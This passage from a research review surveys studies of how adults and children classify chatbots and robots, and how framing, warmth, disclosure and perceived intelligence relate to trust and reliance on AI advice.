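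In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) argues that people keep responding to chatbots socially in some ways even after they have accepted that the system has no inner life. They soften a refusal to a chatbot as if to protect a relationship, for example, or apologize to a coding assistant for unclear instructions. Macrine argues that these responses are neither habit nor belief. Throughout human evolution, she says, only living creatures could keep up a fluent exchange, so the brain treats fluent exchange as a sign that somebody is there.

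Macrine's theory predicts that how strongly people respond socially to a system will depend on how lifelike its conversation is, whatever they believe about it. If so, how people classify the system would have little influence on these responses. However, Macrine does not test the theory with an experiment. Researchers could test it by separately varying how responsive a chatbot is and what they tell people about how it works, then seeing which of the two changes how people treat it.

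Macrine also responds to the depiction account. She accepts that people have always responded to puppets, masks and fictional characters, but points out that these depended on a living performer, writer or reader, while a chatbot keeps up its side of a conversation by itself. This difference is real, but it doesn't refute the depiction account, which is about how people see the thing in front of them and not about what produces its words. For example, a child watching Kermit isn't thinking about the puppeteer.

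People's accounts of their own behavior can also be misleading. In the 2024 survey, people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more, but they were no more likely to take its advice.

### Change since 2023, and culture

The 2023 and 2024 surveys asked the same question about ChatGPT thirteen months apart, so they give a rough idea of the trend. The average consciousness rating fell from 25.6 to 21.5, and the share of people who chose the lowest rating, 1, rose from 33% to 43%. The average among everyone else barely changed, from about 38 to 37, so nearly all of the fall came from more people ruling consciousness out.

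If opinion had not changed, random sampling alone would have less than a 1% chance of producing a ten-point difference in the share of people choosing 1. But Colombatto and colleagues suspect that the two surveys reached different sorts of people, since earlier research had linked using ChatGPT to seeing more consciousness in it, and ChatGPT use was growing.

Half the people in the second survey rated ChatGPT after a task in which they received advice. The other half rated it before the task, as in 2023, and averaged only 18.7, so the task doesn't seem to explain the fall. But two surveys can't establish a trend, and both were about versions of ChatGPT that are now long out of date.

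The link between using chatbots and seeing them as conscious is also less clear than it first seemed. In 2023, people who used ChatGPT more often rated it as more conscious. In 2024, how often people used chatbots like ChatGPT made no significant difference, but people who often used companion apps such as Replika rated ChatGPT as more conscious. As with children and Alexa, it isn't clear whether use leads to the belief or the reverse.

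The influence of culture is even harder to assess. These surveys all come from the United States or a single German university, so they can't test the suggestion that animistic traditions make it easier to place a machine between the living and the lifeless. The German and American results aren't directly comparable either, because the researchers asked different questions about different machines. Chiarella and colleagues suggest that some cultures may look for signs of mind in language and reflection, while others pay more attention to bodies and relationships. If so, a chatbot without a body might seem less like a person in the second kind of culture, regardless of how people there see robots.

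People within one country may not share a concept either. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which the same feature of a chatbot's dialogue made it seem more conscious to some people and less conscious to others. This would be surprising if everyone used the same category and judged membership by the same signs. Averaging responses across the group could hide this difference entirely.

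### How the rival accounts fare

The table gives each account a score based only on the evidence from adults. The scores are judgments, and several could change if researchers put these questions to people who use chatbots every day.

| Account | Fits | Fits badly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New category | Chatbots get a mixed profile, with more intelligence than feeling | In-between answers come with doubt, and some people change theirs within weeks | Weak to fair |
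| Old, blurred boundary | Corporations have a similar profile | Few adult studies ask about biology or relationships | Fair |
| Confusion | Hardly any adults see a person, and few see feelings | Adults still credit chatbots with a good deal of intelligence | Good for feelings, poor for intelligence |
| Automatic responses | People thank Alexa out of habit | Considered ratings are not habits | Good for behavior, poor for belief |
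| Depiction | People switch between an object and a somebody | Cicero and AlphaZero have no obvious character to imagine | Good for voice assistants, unclear for other AIs |
| Pretence | One woman deliberately imagined a friend | Most adults in surveys have no game to play | Explains some individuals |

No single account explains all the evidence. Automatic responses and depiction explain much of how people treat Alexa, but neither explains why people answering a survey alone rate ChatGPT's intelligence at 59 out of 100. The simplest explanation may be that ChatGPT does many things that used to require intelligence, so people call it intelligent without deciding what kind of thing it is.

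Evidence from adults counts against the new-category hypothesis's claim that people have one stable, unified concept of chatbots. It hardly tests the hypothesis's second claim, that only people who grew up with social machines will have a settled category, because that claim predicts that adults will be unsure how to classify chatbots.

Most of the other accounts would also lead us to expect this hesitation, so it favors none of them. Younger people in Etzrodt and Engesser's surveys placed voice assistants slightly closer to persons than older people did. But the students were 24 on average in 2018, so most of them had grown up before Alexa existed. Childhood exposure to smart speakers therefore doesn't explain the difference.

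## What changes a person's classification: speech style, framing and disclosure

One woman in Pradhan and colleagues' study called Alexa an object when it was silent, but could think of it as a person when it answered her. If her view depended on what the machine was doing, a designer might change how she classified it by changing its behavior. Researchers have tested this by varying how a system speaks, what it talks about, how people introduce it and whether anyone explains its limits.

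In most of these experiments, people say how human-like a system seems or which mental capacities it has. In few do they say directly what kind of thing it is. Their answers about human-likeness or mental capacities can change without changing how they classify the system. For example, someone can decide that a chatbot reasons better than she had thought and still regard it as software.

### Voice and the word "I"

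In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) showed 2,165 American adults answers from an imitation chatbot. Some only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". The voice made the system seem more human-like and its answers seem more accurate. The word "I" made answers seem more accurate and less risky, but in only one of the contexts tested.

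Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, reanalysed data from 1,485 of these people to compare generations. Each person had rated the system on five scales, such as machine-like to human-like, giving a total between 5 and 25. Judging from the published regression, the voice raised this total by about half a point, roughly an eighth of a standard deviation. The effect was similar in every generation. The word "I" made no detectable difference to the total.

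This gives little support to Turkle's view that people are wired to hear a first-person voice as human, but the test was weak. The pronoun appeared in a stock phrase that people saw twenty times, and Cohn and colleagues suspect that participants stopped noticing it. Participants also clicked a button to submit questions the researchers had written, rather than having a conversation with the system.

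Generation mattered more than voice. Adults aged 18 to 26 (Generation Z) scored about 1.5 points below the average of the three older generations. They may be more skeptical, or they may see the system as neither human nor an ordinary machine. These scales, like earlier ones, did not allow that answer. The oldest were about 17 when Amazon released Alexa in 2014, so not everyone in the group grew up with talking machines.

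Participants also explained why the system did or didn't seem like a real person. One thought it did because its information was accurate, while another thought it didn't because of "the exact answers". In 106 of the 400 explanations analysed, people cited fixed beliefs about technology, such as that nothing can ever imitate a real person. A better voice seems unlikely to change the mind of someone with such a belief.

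### Feelings, self-reflection and knowledge

What a chatbot talks about may matter more than its pronouns. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2025) examined 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model released in 2024. Three researchers scored each passage on eight features, including knowledge, fluency, emotional expression and self-reflection. Then 123 South Korean adults, who knew that an AI had written the passages, rated how conscious it seemed in each one.

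The researchers fitted a separate equation to each person's 99 ratings:

rating ≈ constant + *b*₁ × (self-reflection) + *b*₂ × (emotional expression) + … + *b*₈ × (knowledge)

A positive weight *b* means the person gave higher consciousness ratings to passages with more of that feature, and a negative weight means the opposite. Self-reflection had a significant weight for 39 people and emotional expression for 35, and these weights were usually positive. Knowledge also had a significant weight for 39 people, but it was usually negative. Recognizing the user's emotions made little difference. A chatbot that said it was sad therefore tended to seem more conscious than one that noticed the user was sad.

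These are the most common patterns, but each appeared in fewer than a third of the participants. For 41 of the 123 participants, the eight features together did not significantly predict the ratings. Fluent language made the chatbot seem more conscious to one group and less conscious to another, perhaps because people differ in whether they associate polished sentences with a person or a machine.

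Kang and colleagues' results are correlations, because they did not rewrite any passages to change one feature at a time. Passages with a lot of self-reflection may also have differed from the others in subject matter.

At the end of the survey, 46% of the South Korean participants gave one of the two highest ratings on a five-point scale for how likely Claude 3 Opus was to be conscious. Only 9% gave the lowest, compared with 33% of the Americans in the 2023 survey about ChatGPT and 43% in the 2024 survey. The difference might be cultural, but the South Koreans had also just judged consciousness 99 times, which may have made the idea seem less far-fetched.

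Other evidence also suggests that better answers alone may not lead people to see chatbots as human. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 2,000 interactions and found that a model's warmth and its grasp of what the user was thinking or feeling predicted how human-like people found it. The model's competence predicted how useful people found it and how far they trusted it, but not how human-like it seemed.

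In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), people also shared a chatbot's feelings more when it had a made-up human identity, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. People can share a character's feelings without believing the character is real, so this is weak evidence about how they classify chatbots.

### A month with a warmer chatbot

The strongest evidence that a chatbot's manner can change beliefs comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They trained a "steering vector", a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. Here the trait was seeking a relationship with the user, through humor, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and personal interest. They used different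 amounts of the pattern to make five versions of one chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On 100-point scales, people with the warmer versions differed from people with the colder ones as follows:

- They placed their chatbot 14.5 points closer to "friend" and further from "tool".
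- They gave ratings 11.0 points higher for how conscious AI seems.
- They gave ratings 4.9 points higher for whether AI really is conscious and has feelings.

The effect on how conscious AI seemed to participants was more than twice the effect on whether they believed it was conscious. Evidently, a chatbot can seem conscious to people without their concluding that it is. Most participants still thought AI was not truly conscious, and on average they saw their chatbot as more of a tool than a friend.

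The belief that AI really is conscious seems to take time to shift. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation, and a month later the warmer versions had made no significant difference to this belief. Repeated conversations may be necessary to shift it, or the effect of a single conversation may have faded by then.

The subject of conversation mattered too. People assigned to discuss personal and emotional topics placed the chatbot 5.7 points closer to "friend" than people who discussed politics. Two people could therefore form different impressions of the same chatbot because one asks about her divorce and the other about tax policy.

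These comparisons are between warm versions and deliberately cold ones, so they probably overstate the effect of making an ordinary chatbot warmer. But ordinary chatbots are already fairly warm. On a scale from 0 (the tested model's normal manner) to 1 (the warmest version), Kirk and colleagues put the median model released in 2025 at 0.28.

### Machine, tool or companion

People often hear about a chatbot from an advertisement, a teacher or a friend before they use it. In an early experiment on such introductions, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) told each participant that an AI had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives, though the AI was the same for everyone (*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*). Those who believed that it cared found it more trustworthy and empathetic and thought it performed better.

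Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested introductions that describe what kind of thing a language model is. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 American adults without AI expertise to watch one of three videos or none. The videos were each under five minutes long and had the same narrator and similar graphics.

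An earlier report of the experiment, *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, gives some of the videos' wording. In the machine video, the narrator said that language models "simply predict what word comes next". The tool video suggested uses such as summarizing text. In the companion video, the narrator compared talking to a language model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you".

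Participants then rated how capable language models were of 40 things, such as reasoning or feeling tired, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). Only the companion video raised these ratings. The table compares the people who watched it with everyone else. It also includes answers to a separate question about how human-like language models are.

| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Companion video | Other three groups | Difference |
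|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 | 0.53 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 | 0.53 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 | 0.02 |
| Human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 | 0.47 |

Chen and colleagues report differences in averages, but their confidence intervals allow a rough estimate of the standardized effect. For cognitive capacities, the interval for the 117 people in the companion group runs from 4.85 to 5.14, which gives:

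standard error ≈ (5.14 − 4.85) ÷ 3.92 ≈ 0.074

standard deviation ≈ 0.074 × √117 ≈ 0.80

effect size ≈ 0.53 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 0.66

By the usual conventions, this is a medium to large effect for a video of less than five minutes. The effect on ratings of emotional capacities was about the same size. Yet people who had just heard a language model compared to a caring friend still rated its emotional capacities at only 2.15 out of 7, so the video raised their estimates without convincing most of them that the model has feelings.

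Some participants may have repeated what they had just heard. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the companion video mentioned, so repetition can't explain all of it. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted, which is harder to rule out.

The companion video did not increase people's trust in language models. Its viewers rated their trust in the models' outputs at 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 among viewers of the tool video.

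In August 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants, and the companion video again raised the ratings. This time they also tested reliance. Each participant answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach, with help from a fictitious AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and, independently, half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that people can dive at a sunken city and then that diving there is completely banned.

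The video people watched made no significant difference to how often they agreed with Theta overall, and all four groups agreed between 74% and 77% of the time. People agreed with 62% of contradictory answers and 85% of consistent ones. This gap was larger among those who watched the machine video, who agreed with 57% of contradictory answers and 87% of consistent ones.

Among people who watched no video, a contradiction cut the odds of agreeing with Theta (the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of not agreeing) to about 35% of what they were for a consistent answer. Among people who watched the machine video, it cut them to about 19%. The larger drop doesn't mean that the machine-video group answered more questions correctly. Half of the contradictory answers reached the right conclusion, so someone who rejected them all would have been wrong half the time.

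These results don't fit a simple account in which people's classification of a model determines how they behave toward it. The companion video changed which mental capacities people attributed to language models, but not how often they followed Theta. The machine video made people warier of contradictions without changing the mental capacities they attributed. It may have done this by explaining how these systems produce text, since someone who knows that a model predicts one word after another has a reason to expect contradictions, whatever kind of thing she thinks it is.

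Using the system may also weaken the effect of an introduction. People who had watched the companion video rated language models' cognitive capacities at 5.41 if they had already answered the questions with Theta, and at 5.83 if they had not. The drop was similar among people who had watched the tool video. Theta was unusually unreliable, though, and a better system might have had the opposite effect.

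### Telling people what a system is

Several early studies suggested that explaining robots to children makes little difference. Children still credited a robot with thoughts and feelings after researchers showed them how people program or control it, or introduced it as a machine. In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) suggested that this was because children can believe both that people built a robot and that it has a mind. Learning that it is a machine therefore gives them no reason to doubt that it has a mind. An explanation might work better if it directly addressed whether the robot has one.

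They tested this with 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine. Each child spent about twelve minutes with Nao, the small humanoid robot that Flanagan and colleagues also used. The robot played a guessing game, told a story and danced. An adult interrupted 14 times. For half the children, she explained what Nao lacked. After the story, for instance, she said that "robots can only say what is in their computer". For the other half, she talked about unrelated things, such as the dragons and witches in fairy tales. Nao said the same things to both groups.

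The last column of the table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations.

| Measure | Adult explained | Adult did not explain | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human mental traits (1–5) | 1.60 | 3.53 | 2.98 |
| General human-likeness (1–5) | 2.22 | 3.53 | 2.15 |
| Being alive (1–5) | 1.79 | 2.95 | 1.35 |
| Similarity to the child (1–5) | 1.89 | 2.74 | 1.19 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.89 | 4.33 | 0.58 |
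| From human (1) to machine (9) | 6.00 | 5.03 | 0.57 |
| Feeling of being with someone (1–5) | 3.46 | 3.78 | 0.37 |
| Closeness (1–5) | 3.75 | 3.89 | 0.19 (not significant) |

The first two differences are very large by the standards of psychology. But van Straten and colleagues point out that the questions about mental traits closely matched what the adult had said, so some children may have been repeating what they had been told. The scale from human to machine is the closest measure of what kind of thing the children thought Nao was, and their answers moved by only one point. Even after 14 explanations, the average child placed Nao just one point to the machine side of the middle, and so did not see it as a plain machine.

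They also felt about as close to the robot as the other children did. According to the University of Amsterdam (2021), Van Straten later concluded from her doctoral research that children may see robots as potential friends regardless of what they know about the technology.

Adults who use chatbots usually know that they are talking to a machine. In an experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a label saying they were talking to an AI. Afterwards, 99% of them correctly said that they had talked to a chatbot, but so did 98% of those who saw no label. Nearly 30% of the people without a label wrongly remembered seeing one. The label had little confusion to correct in this experiment, but labels could matter more on a phone line or a social network, where people may be unsure whether they are talking to a machine.

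The results with Nao suggest another limit to disclosure. Telling someone "This is an AI" is like telling a child that a robot is a machine. She can accept it and still believe that the AI understands or cares about her. A notice that described specific limits might have more effect, but it would have to be true, and some claims about what chatbots lack are more certain than others.

Some new policies require chatbots to keep reminding users that they are not human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, warn that these reminders may do nothing, or may harm isolated people who rely on a chatbot for comfort. One argument, reported by The Independent, is that a reminder could add to the distress of someone confiding in a chatbot. This is plausible, but it comes from an opinion paper, not an experiment (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they're talking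 to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). The two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them (Michigan State University, 2026).

### What systems say about themselves

A chatbot can also describe itself, and its developer influences what it says. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, a published set of rules for its models, OpenAI told them not to claim confidently that they are conscious or that they aren't. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids Claude to deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks. It also describes Claude as a new kind of entity, though users may not see it that way.

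Chatbots often give a standard denial when asked directly whether they are conscious. *AI models as consciousness attributors* cautions that such denials may reflect training or company policy. They are therefore poor evidence of whether a system is conscious, but they could still influence what people believe.

In the 2020 experiment with children, an adult gave the explanation, partly because a robot that explained its own lack of a self might seem self-aware. In *Transparent robots* (2023), a robot itself told some of 276 children aged eight to ten that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. Those children trusted it less than the others did and, unlike the children in the earlier study, also felt less close to it. Both effects were partly linked to seeing the robot as less human. The explanation may have had more effect because it came from the robot, but other differences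 between the two studies could also explain the result.

The evidence from adults is less direct, because neither of the two studies isolates the effect of a chatbot's statements about its own consciousness. The warmer chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' experiment claimed lived experience, but they also joked, expressed emotion and took an interest in the user, so the claims may not have caused the change in beliefs. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that self-reflection makes a chatbot seem more conscious to some people, but the researchers did not vary self-reflection experimentally.

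Chatbots may also influence how people see other AI systems. In *AI models as consciousness attributors*, Kang and Kim had nine models each rate, 30 times, the passages that the South Korean adults had judged. The adults had fallen into seven groups based on which features influenced their judgments, but 268 of the models' 270 sets of ratings most resembled those of one group, the people who gave self-reflection a lot of weight. Someone who asks several chatbots whether an AI seems conscious may therefore get much the same answer from each, even where people might disagree.

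Researchers could test whether a chatbot's self-description changes how adults classify it by varying only its reply when someone asks whether it is conscious. The chatbot could flatly deny being conscious, claim to be conscious, or say that nobody knows. Researchers could also include a long, thoughtful denial, because if self-reflection makes a chatbot seem conscious, a careful explanation of why it probably has no inner life might persuade some people that it has one.

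## Classification, trust and overreliance

How people classify a chatbot matters for oversight mainly if it changes whether they act on its answers. How much people rely on a system does not always depend on how they classify it. A driver can think of a satnav as a gadget and still follow its wrong directions, and someone can think of a chatbot as a friend and still ignore its advice. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a video that presented language models as companions led people to attribute more of a mind to the models but did not change how often they agreed with one.

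### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

Stated trust is how far people say they trust a system when asked. Reliance is acting on its output. A man who says in a survey that he distrusts AI, then copies a chatbot's answer into his tax return, has low stated trust and high reliance. Overreliance means following a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right.

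Each mistake has its own rate:

overreliance rate = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice

underreliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

It makes sense to count only advice that contradicts a person's first answer, because if the advice matches that answer, nobody can tell whether she followed it.

Suppose an AI contradicts a doctor's first diagnosis 100 times and is right 80 times. The doctor accepts 75 of the AI's diagnoses, 60 correct and 15 wrong. Her underreliance rate is 25%, because she rejects 20 of the 80 correct diagnoses, and her overreliance rate is 75%, because she accepts 15 of the 20 wrong ones. A colleague facing the same cases also accepts 75 diagnoses, all of them correct, so his underreliance rate is about 6% and his overreliance rate is zero. A study that reported only how often each doctor followed the AI would show no difference between them.

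### Advice under ChatGPT's name

In a 2024 study by Colombatto and colleagues, 410 American adults rated ChatGPT's consciousness and also did a task that measured their reliance on it. Each answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, they saw a choice attributed to ChatGPT and could switch their own. The advice came from people who had answered the same questions earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy and format.

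The advice contradicted people's first answers on 38.6% of questions, and they switched in 58.3% of those cases. Switching barely changed their overall accuracy, which was 62.7% before the advice and 63.1% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A little algebra explains why. Each question had two possible answers, so when a person and the adviser disagreed, exactly one of them was right. Every switch therefore either corrected a mistake or created one. Let *r* be the share of all questions on which only the adviser was right, and *w* the share on which only the person was right. If people switch in a share *s* of conflicts, whoever is right, then:

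change in accuracy = *s* × *r* − *s* × *w* = *s*(*r* − *w*)

The adviser's overall accuracy, *a*, is *r* plus the share of questions that both got right. The person's own accuracy, *h*, is *w* plus that same share. Subtracting one from the other gives *r* − *w* = *a* − *h*, so:

change in accuracy = *s*(*a* − *h*)

Here the advice was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as the people receiving it. The formula gives 0.583 × (0.625 − 0.627) ≈ −0.001, a loss of about a tenth of a percentage point, which is close to the tiny change the researchers observed.

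The table shows what the same rate of switching would have done with a worse or a better adviser.

| Adviser's accuracy | Change if people switch in 58.3% of conflicts | Change if they always switch |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −13 points | −23 points |
| 62.5% | about nil | about nil |
| 90% | +16 points | +27 points |

With the 40% adviser, people would do best never to switch, so switching 58.3% of the time is far too often. With the 90% adviser, the same rate is too low, because it leaves people about 79% accurate when they could have reached 90%. To judge whether people follow a system too often or too rarely, we therefore need to know how accurate the system is and how accurate its users would be without it.

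The formula also assumes that people switch as readily to wrong answers as to right ones. Colombatto and colleagues do not report the two error rates, but their averages imply rough figures. *r* and *w* must add up to 0.386 and differ by 0.002, so each is about 0.19. For accuracy to rise by 0.4 points, people must have switched in about 60% of the conflicts where the advice was right and 57% of those where it was wrong. That gives an underreliance rate of about 40% and an overreliance rate of about 57%.

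So people could hardly tell good advice from bad. Someone who could tell perfectly would have scored about 82% by switching only when the adviser was right, even though the adviser was no better at geography than they were. Knowing better when to follow advice would have helped much more here than following it more or less often.

Counting conflicts also misses some errors. On about 18% of the questions, the person and the adviser chose the same wrong country. These cases make up nearly half of the mistakes people made before seeing any advice, and nothing on the screen would have prompted them to think again. An overseer who looks closely only when an AI's answer surprises her would also miss the errors she shares with it. Shared errors may have been unusually common here because the advice came from other people, who tend to be ignorant of the same countries. A language model might make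 different mistakes.

Participants who happened to get better advice were no more willing to take it. People also didn't grow warier during the task, switching in 57% of conflicts in the first half and 60% in the second. According to the published procedure, though, participants got no feedback on the country questions, so they had little chance to find out how good the advice was.

### Perceived intelligence and perceived feeling

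Among these 410 people, those who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took more of its advice. Each additional ten points on the 100-point intelligence scale was associated with roughly three or four more switches per hundred conflicts. Those who credited it with more experience took slightly less advice. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine with emotions to be volatile or biased, which are undesirable traits in a source of facts.

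People who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they switched to its answers, another measure of trust, slightly less often (−0.10). The second correlation is too weak to rely on. The researchers had planned for 200 participants but recruited more after an unclear result, which makes ordinary significance tests less reliable. They therefore also compared how well rival hypotheses predicted the data. The data were about fifty times more likely if consciousness ratings and switching were uncorrelated than if they were positively correlated, but did not show whether the correlation was zero or slightly negative.

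One possible reason for this near-absence of a link is that people's idea of consciousness combines intelligence with feeling. If people are more likely to take advice from an AI they see as intelligent, but less likely to take it from one they see as having feelings, the two effects could roughly cancel out.

Measuring only stated trust would have suggested that people who see a mind in ChatGPT defer to it. An earlier experiment by Kulms and Kopp, which Colombatto and colleagues cite, likewise found that human-like design affected what people said about trust more than what they did. Their behavior depended more on how accurate the advice was. Still, people who said they trusted ChatGPT on the countries task did follow it more (a correlation of 0.58), although this leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained.

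People's habits with other machines also predicted how much advice they took. Someone who used Siri or Alexa more than once a day would be expected to switch about 21 percentage points more often than someone who had never used a voice assistant. The same difference in use of companion apps such as Replika predicted switching about 16 points less often. Companion-app users also rated ChatGPT as more conscious, so in this group, seeing more consciousness in it went with deferring to it less on matters of fact. Perhaps voice assistants accustom people to getting facts from a machine in a way that companion apps don't, but the survey can't show that.

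All these links are correlations. Someone who knows little geography may both admire ChatGPT's intelligence and switch answers often, without the admiration causing the switching. The task was also about populations, where a capacity for emotion is of little use. The researchers point out that it might matter more when people want advice about a relationship or their mental health. The advice was also just a country's name, with no voice, reasons or confident explanation, so the study didn't test how those features affect reliance.

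The researchers also excluded 82 people who too often failed to report which country ChatGPT had just chosen. Excluding them makes sense in an experiment about taking advice, but people who have stopped noticing what the AI says are among those who would worry an employer most.

The study also had no comparison group who believed that the advice came from people, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT's name made anyone more deferential. Euro Security's *When machines seem more credible than humans* (2026) describes research from two universities where members of the study's team work. People in that research rated answers from AI systems as more credible than identical answers from humans. This hints at an effect of the name, though credibility ratings are a form of stated trust.

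Finally, nobody asked the participants what kind of thing they took ChatGPT to be. If two people both rated its intelligence at 80, one thinking of it as a colleague and the other as a very good reference book, this evidence suggests they would switch about equally often.

### Competence and warmth

Unlike the survey, an experiment can change the chatbot and measure how trust responds. Kadambi and colleagues had 115 people, mostly students in Los Angeles, each complete 18 exchanges with a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0. Hidden instructions told the chatbot how competent and how warm to be, at a minimal, medium or maximal level. For about half of the participants, the instructions instead concerned two kinds of empathy: working out what the user was thinking or feeling, and sharing the user's emotions.

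The table gives the change in people's ratings, on a seven-point scale, when an instruction went from minimal to maximal.

| Quality varied | Trust | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.31 | no significant change |
| Warmth | +0.60 | +1.31 |
| Working out the user's state of mind | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| Sharing the user's emotions | no significant change | +0.49 |

Competence increased people's trust far more than warmth did, which fits the link between perceived intelligence and taking advice. A designer could therefore make a chatbot much less human-like without losing much trust. Warmth still had some influence, even though a friendlier manner is not evidence that an answer is right.

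Most of the effect of competence came from going from minimal to medium, which raised trust by 1.97 points. Going from medium to maximal added only 0.34. People may struggle to tell a good system from an excellent one once both sound capable. However, the levels were only instructions, and the maximal chatbot may not have been much more accurate than the medium one, in which case people were right to trust them about equally.

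The qualities were also hard to vary separately. The instruction to work out the user's state of mind raised ratings of this sort of empathy by only 0.31 points, but ratings of the chatbot's competence by 0.80. The instruction may therefore have affected trust by making the chatbot seem more competent rather than more empathetic.

Comparing conversation topics partly tests whether emotion matters more in personal matters. People found the chatbot more human-like when they discussed relationships or a healthy lifestyle than when they discussed biology or history, but they did not trust it significantly more or less. Each person discussed only one topic, so the groups compared were small. More importantly, Kadambi and colleagues measured trust only with ratings. Ratings and behavior pointed in different directions in the country questions, so we can't assume that an extra 0.60 points of trust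 from warmth would lead people to accept more wrong answers.

### Robots with a mind, a heart or a body

Children as young as seven make a similar distinction between a machine that can think and one that can feel. In three studies, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi showed 287 American children aged six to nine pictures of robots that differed only in color. An experimenter described one robot as having capacities of the mind, another those of the heart and a third those of the body, the three clusters that Weisman and colleagues had found. In the first two studies, a fourth robot had none of these capacities.

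The second study, with 96 children, gave the clearest ratings because the experimenter also said what each robot lacked and checked that the children understood. The children answered on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot).

| Question | Mind | Heart | Body | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How similar is it to kids like you? | 1.32 | 1.46 | 1.40 | 0.52 |
| Would you want to be friends with it? | 2.03 | 1.98 | 1.75 | 1.27 |
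| How nice is it? | 1.94 | 2.45 | 2.02 | 1.56 |
| How smart is it? | 2.28 | 1.51 | 1.34 | 0.79 |
| Would you like to learn from it? | 2.02 | 1.62 | 1.51 | 0.99 |

The children saw a robot as more like themselves if it had any human capacity, and the three robots scored about the same on similarity regardless of which capacity they had. But the children preferred to learn from the robot with a mind, which a single measure of human-likeness would have missed.

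The third study tested which robot the children would follow. In one version, two robots gave different names to an unfamiliar object, and the child said what she thought it was called. From about age seven and a half, children chose the name given by the robot with a mind over the name given by the robot with a heart more often than chance, in at least 63% of cases. In the other version, the robots had given toys, stickers or cookies to children who had none, and the child chose which robot's generosity to copy. The children showed no preference at any age, although the experimenter had said that the robot with a heart knew what was nice and what was mean. They had little basis for choosing, because nobody told them how much each robot had given.

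Because the robots looked the same and the researchers varied the order and colors, the descriptions must have caused the differences. This is stronger causal evidence than the survey of adults provides. But the design made an effect somewhat easier to find, because a child who hears that a robot can remember things and figure things out has practically been told that it will know what things are called. The objects' names were also invented, so no answer was wrong, and the study can show which robot children believe but not whether they believe it too much.

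Younger children can take mistakes into account when they see them. The Sector's *Do preschoolers prefer to learn from competent robots, or incompetent humans?* describes an experiment at Concordia University in which children watched a video of a woman and a small humanoid robot. Five-year-olds were much more likely to prefer the robot when it was competent and the woman was not, while three-year-olds had no preference. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* makes a stronger claim, but the children in that research also watched videos, and the robot's novelty may have added to its appeal.

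### Asking ChatGPT instead of a parent

*Mum or the Machine* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Kim Astor and colleagues at Uppsala University involving 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds. For each of 21 questions, the children chose whether ChatGPT or their own parent would answer, and only the one chosen replied. The parent answered by phone from another room, and ChatGPT answered aloud through an iPad.

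Seven of the questions were factual, such as how far away the moon is. Seven were about the child's own life, such as her first word. The last seven were about understanding other people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing. The researchers scored each set from −7 (always the parent) to +7 (always the AI). The table gives these scores as the average number of questions, out of seven, that children put to ChatGPT.

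| Type of question | Age 6 | Age 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Other people | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| The child's own life | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The researchers had expected children to prefer the AI for facts and their parents for questions about the children themselves. They had made no prediction for questions about other people, which the children treated much like questions about the moon. One child explained, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me."

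That remark is about who knows what, and it doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT is a person or a thing. On the whole it is sensible. Six-year-olds chose less sensibly when they put about two of the seven questions about their own lives to ChatGPT, which had information about their names and interests but not about their first words. Some may just have wanted to hear its answer.

About 70% of the six-year-olds and 94% of the eight-year-olds also said that the AI could make mistakes. Yet only one eight-year-old in the whole group thought that a parent knew more than the AI. Astor and colleagues call this combination a "developmental paradox", but the two beliefs are compatible. An eight-year-old can think that an encyclopedia contains errors but still covers more than her father knows. The study did not test whether children notice the AI's errors when they hear them.

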